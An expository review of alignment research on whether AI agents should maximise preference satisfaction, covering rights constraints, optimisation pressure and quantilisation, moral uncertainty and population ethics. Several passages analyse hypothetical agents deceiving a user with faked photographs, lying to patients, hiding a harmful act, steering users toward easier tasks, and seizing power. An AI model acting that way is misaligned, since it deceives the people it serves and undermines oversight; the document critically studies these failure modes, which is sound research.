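Even when people make their own final choice, a single system that serves all of them can fail to benefit some. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study this mathematically for programs that offer everyone the same kind of shortlist. A shortlist can help by removing an option that a user might choose by mistake. If Alice picks the best of three routes 90 per cent of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second best, a map that shows her only the best and the worst will get her to the right one every time. Song and colleagues prove that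 the program with the highest total utility always ranks the options without randomness. But they also find cases in which only a program with some randomness makes every type of user better off than choosing alone. In those cases, the program that maximises total utility leaves at least one type of user no better off than without a shortlist.

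## Is preference satisfaction the right thing to maximise?

Song and colleagues' shortlist program already achieves its objective, so better data wouldn't help the users who gain nothing from it. Critics of preference utilitarianism argue, for several reasons, that an agent should have a different objective even if it could maximise preference satisfaction perfectly.

### Are preferences a poor stand-in for values?

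Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject what they call preferentism, the view that people roughly maximise a utility function and that AI systems should satisfy their preferences. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to someone, not the thing that matters.
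2. Some values have no common scale, so no utility function fully represents what people want.
3. Rationality doesn't require people to have a utility function, and expected utility theory can't tell us which preferences are acceptable.
4. An agent should therefore treat preferences as evidence, and follow standards that suit its role.

For example, a woman has to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country where she would be materially secure but have no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, but that doesn't mean she finds them equally good. If she did, an extra €10 a month in the second country would make her prefer moving, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent her view, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

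Defenders of expected utility theory reply that someone could exploit her. Suppose she has an offer from the secure country that includes the €10. She swaps it for a place in the democracy, since she doesn't prefer either. Then she swaps that for an offer from the secure country without the €10, for the same reason. She has now lost €10 a month for nothing. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, citing the philosopher Elliott Thornley, she can avoid this without ranking the two countries if she never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down.

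They also think RLHF already teaches models the standards of a role, even if its developers describe it differently. Labellers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than report what they want for themselves. A good assistant would explain the two countries to the woman and leave the choice to her. When a system affects many people, those people would negotiate its standards.

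Some recent papers support parts of this argument. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises training for treating a deep moral commitment the same way as a surface preference. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that the labels stay fixed when the users change.

The best reply is that negotiated standards also need a way to settle conflicts. Suppose most readers would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the writers object. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the writers might have a veto. But a veto puts one writer's wishes above the wishes of any number of readers, which is itself a decision about how to weigh them. If the two sides bargain instead, the result will depend partly on how well each side could do without a deal, and animals can't bargain.

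Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that an agent could follow the standards people *would* agree to, and that people can use separate systems when the effects on others are small. They also expect principles to be easier to agree on than a ranking of all outcomes. This is plausible, since people can agree that self-driving cars should stop at red lights without agreeing on how to compare lives. But to work out a hypothetical agreement, a designer has to make choices much like those a preference utilitarian has to make: who takes part, what they know and what happens if they fail to agree.

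Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferentism, but they worry that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. Where bribery is normal, for example, people might accept an assistant that arranges bribes. Kazeev and Phan would make competence the agent's objective and require the agent to pursue it accurately, honestly and lawfully. This rules out the bribes but leaves open trade-offs such as whether to plant a tree that Ana wants and Ben doesn't. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that the standards of a role may override preferences in some circumstances, which an agent would need to be able to identify.

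The objection is a good reason for a designer not to let an agent invent a ranking that the woman doesn't have. It is much less helpful when people know exactly what they want but can't all have it.

### Does adding people up ignore their rights?

A surgeon could kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. If each life is worth 1 unit, this raises the total by 4. Nobody involved is malicious, so excluding antisocial preferences wouldn't protect the visitor.

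Critics argue that a sum allows enough gains to some people to outweigh any loss to another, and that there are things nobody may do to a person however much others gain. If both claims are true, maximising the sum is sometimes wrong. Rawls's explanation was that utilitarians reason about a whole society as if it were one person. It makes sense for a woman to put up with pain at the dentist's because she will have healthier teeth later, but someone who is harmed for the benefit of others may get nothing in return. Nozick similarly thought of rights as limits on what we may do to people, not as goods to include in a total.

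The philosopher R. M. Hare, himself a preference utilitarian, replied by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules they have learned, such as "don't kill patients". At the critical level, someone with enough time, information and impartiality works out which rules satisfy preferences best. Suppose surgeons who allowed themselves exceptions killed one visitor in each of ten operations, saving five patients in nine of them and none in the tenth. The operations would save a net 35 lives. But if the news kept people away from hospitals and 50 of them died, a strict rule against killing patients would be better by 15 lives.

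Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related distinction between the procedure an AI system follows and the standard we use to judge the results. A designer could accept preference utilitarianism as the standard and still build an agent that follows firm rules.

But Hare's reply is less reassuring about a machine than about a surgeon, because a very capable agent might judge individual cases accurately and keep the killing secret. If its objective were total preference satisfaction, it would follow the rule only as long as it expected doing so to increase that total. The designer could make the visitor safer by including the rules in the objective, but preference utilitarianism would then be the theory behind the designer's choice of objective rather than the agent's goal.

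Another reply is to maximise the sum under limits on harm, as in the minimum levels of welfare that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested:

maximise Σ wₙuₙ, subject to uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n

where bₙ is the least that person n may end up with. An absolute minimum wouldn't help the visitor, because at least one person dies whatever the surgeon does. But the minimum could be whatever each person would have if the surgeon did nothing. The visitor would have lived and the patients would have died, so only the visitor's limit stands in the way.

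Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best option under such limits also maximises a sum that gives extra weight to the people the limits protect. Here the visitor would need a weight of 5, compared with 1 for each patient, for killing him to be no better than leaving him alone. A designer can therefore impose the limits and still maximise a sum, but the weights will depend on the situation.

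A rule that nobody may end up worse off than if the agent had done nothing would stop the agent from closing a factory that poisons a town, because the owner would lose money. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider softer limits, including one that lets each person lose up to a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained. They acknowledge that whoever sets the limits has a lot of power and leave open who that should be.

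### What does a powerful optimiser find?

A designer can also make mistakes in the formula or its limits, and these matter more the harder an agent searches. Any formula for what people want will probably be slightly wrong. A powerful agent considers far more plans than its designers could test and picks the one with the highest score. The plans the formula overrates most tend to have very high scores, so the agent is likely to pick one of them. niplav thinks philosophers underestimate how strange the results of very strong optimisation can be.

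Suppose an agent can choose from a million plans. For all but one of them, the formula gives exactly the right score, and these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The formula gives the remaining plan a score of 1,000, but its true value is −10,000. If the designers check 1,000 plans at random, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that they will find no errors. What happens next depends on how the agent chooses:

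| Method | Chance of choosing the bad plan | Expected true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 100 plans drawn at random | 0.01% | 98 |
| Best of all million plans | 100% | −10,000 |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 0.01% | 98.5 |
| Random choice from the top 0.01% | 1% | −1 |

A weak agent does well with this formula, but one that can search every plan does terribly. The last two rows show quantilisation, a form of limited optimisation in which the agent picks at random from the highest-scoring plans instead of taking the best one. Choosing from the top 1 per cent gives up almost nothing here and avoids nearly all the danger. This works because bad plans are rare. If half of the top 1 per cent were bad, choosing among them at random would be nearly as dangerous as choosing the best.

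Another remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its objective. Suppose it also considers a second formula, which differs from the first only in giving the bad plan its true value of −10,000. If the agent gives this formula a 5 per cent chance of being right, the bad plan has an expected score of 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 10,000 = 450. That is still far above 100, so the agent chooses it. With a 10 per cent chance, the expected score is −100 and the agent chooses a good plan. So uncertainty helps only if the agent gives the right formula a high enough probability, and perhaps nobody has thought of that formula.

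People could also check the plan before the agent acts, and in an assistance game the agent would often have a reason to ask them to. If they reject the bad plan 99 per cent of the time, and the agent then uses the best of the others, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −1. If the agent instead picks from the top 1 per cent of plans and people check its choice, the expected loss from the bad plan falls to 0.01, so the two safeguards work much better together.

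That calculation assumes that people are no more likely than usual to overrate a plan that the formula overrates. Kazeev and Phan give a reason to doubt this. When people judge work beyond their expertise, they rely on signs such as fluency, confidence and length, so training on their approval rewards the appearance of competence. A formula learned from such judgements would probably make the same mistakes.

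The argument applies to any formula that an agent maximises, including one for happiness. It is a reason to limit how hard an agent optimises, but not a reason to prefer one moral theory to another.

### Should the agent maximise happiness instead?

Hedonistic utilitarians object that satisfying a person's wish doesn't benefit them if they never find out about it, and conclude that satisfying preferences matters only when it makes people happier.

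Oesterheld adapted his formula to one version of this view in 2018, treating happiness as the belief that one's preferences are satisfied. He changed only the last term:

Preference version: U(str@i) = Σ P(u | str@i) × u(h)

Happiness version: H(str@i) = Σ P(u | str@i) × E[u(h) | str]

The term u(h) is the utility of what actually happens. E[u(h) | str] is the utility one would expect given only the person's physical state, including her memories. Oesterheld's example is Anna, who wants above all to preserve the environment. She has read about it, visited the Arctic and talked to experts. If her memories indicate that the environment is in bad condition, she counts as unhappy under the formula.

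The happiness version rewards deception, though Oesterheld doesn't discuss this. Suppose Anna wants only that a particular forest survive, and that its survival is worth 1 to her. An agent can protect the forest and send her photographs, or let a company cut it down and send her equally convincing fakes. Suppose also that people with memories like hers are right about their forests 95 per cent of the time. The happiness version then gives Anna 0.95 either way, so the agent should deceive her if the company benefits even slightly. The preference version gives her 1 if the forest survives and 0 if it doesn't, whatever she believes.

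This reward might disappear if deception became common. If half of all forests survive, and people see convincing photographs in 90 per cent of those cases and 5 per cent of the others, someone who sees such photographs and believes the forest has survived is right about 95 per cent of the time. If agents faked photographs whenever a forest was lost, so that people saw them in 90 per cent of cases either way, that figure would drop to 50 per cent. A formula that took this into account would give Anna only 0.5.

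But Anna would still feel happy, because she doesn't know about the fakes. The formula measures what her memories justify, which can differ from what she believes. Oesterheld illustrates this with Bob, whose knowledge of accident rates implies a 0.01 per cent chance of dying in a car crash next year. Bob thinks he is a better driver than most and puts the chance at 0.0001 per cent, so he is happier than the formula implies. If we changed the formula to use people's actual beliefs, the agent could again score higher by deceiving Anna, no matter how common such deception was.

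An agent that maximises preference satisfaction might tell useful lies. Kazeev and Phan point out that exaggerating the benefits of a treatment can make patients more likely to stick to it. If a patient cares much more about recovering than about hearing the truth, lying would satisfy the patient's preferences better overall. Kazeev and Phan therefore want the agent to be honest however good the outcome of a lie would be.

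The preference version can also reward an agent for changing Anna until she is glad the forest has gone. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* describes an extreme case, a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her intense new ones for whatever is already true. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes her strongly prefer that it be even.

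The paper suggests satisfying people's existing preferences where possible and changing them only where it isn't. For example, if a teenager who sings terribly longs to be a pop star, her parents might reasonably encourage her to take up painting. But the paper finds no reason for this rule within preference utilitarianism, because the rule seems to depend on valuing people's autonomy.

### Mixing several theories

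A designer who can't decide between these theories could assign each a credence, the probability that it is right, and have the agent maximise the average of their scores, weighted by credence. Suppose the designer gives preference utilitarianism 60 per cent and the happiness version 40 per cent, and that the company's gain from Anna's forest counts for 0.3 under both. Protecting the forest scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98. Cutting it down and deceiving her scores 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.68, so the agent protects the forest.

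But if we multiply all the happiness scores by 10, protecting the forest scores 4.4 and deceiving her scores 5.18. Neither theory determines how its units compare with the other's, just as nothing determined how Ann's utility compares with Ben's. Normalisation would give the theories a common scale, but the result could depend on which options were on the list.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that any exchange rate between total and average welfare will fail if the population changes enough. Suppose a designer adds the two together, multiplying the average by eight billion so that they count equally in a population of that size. Eight billion people with a welfare of 1 each then score 16 billion, but eight trillion people with a welfare of 0.01 each score about 80 billion, nearly all of it from the total. According to Eckersley,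 a "parliament" in which moral theories vote on what to do has a similar problem.

### Keeping the objective uncertain

Eckersley's own proposal is that an agent making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a utility function at all. He bases this on impossibility theorems in population ethics, which deals with choices that affect how many people exist. One of the simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, compares worlds like these:

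- World 1 has a million people with excellent lives, at a welfare of 100.
- World 2 has the same people at 101, and a huge number of others at 1.
- World 3 has as many people as world 2, all at 2.
- World 4 has as many people as world 3, all at 3.

World 2 seems at least as good as world 1, since everyone in world 1 is better off in world 2 and the extra people have lives worth living. World 3 seems at least as good as world 2, because everyone in it is equally well off and, if there are enough extra people, the gains are enormous. World 4 is better than world 3 because everyone is better off. But many people also think that a world of excellent lives can be at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, so they would judge world 1 at least as good as world 4. If all four judgements were right, world 1 would be better than itself.

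A preference utilitarian who adds up welfare rejects the last judgement, and ranks world 4 above world 1 once world 4 has more than about 33 million people. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. Some accept it, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one answer into a machine while people disagree so much.

He suggests leaving some comparisons undecided, like the woman's choice between two countries. At least two of the four have to be undecided, because any three would settle the fourth. Alternatively, the agent could assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every consistent ranking contradicts at least one of the four judgements, so their probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one judgement has a probability of 25 per cent or more. In a circle of n judgements, the figure is 1/n.

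An agent must still act when a comparison is undecided. It could wait, ask a person, choose at random or look for a better option, though Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. If the agent can assign probabilities to the rankings, it could take the option most likely to be best when the lead is large enough, and ask for help otherwise. But this rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. If one treatment has a 90 per cent chance of being slightly better than another and a 10 per cent chance of being much worse, an agent following the rule may still choose it. The agent could weigh the stakes by averaging over the rankings, but that would require a common scale, and the agent would then be maximising a single formula again.

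Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents uncertain of their objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. One reason to doubt the second claim is that an agent torn between two goals might take control of a power grid that would help with both.

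Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more limited use of undecided comparisons. An assistant that tries to score well across all its tasks has a reason to talk its user into setting easier ones. The assistant they propose would have clear preferences about how to do each task but none between one series of tasks and another, so it would gain nothing by influencing what the user asks for. It is still unclear how to build this into a large system.
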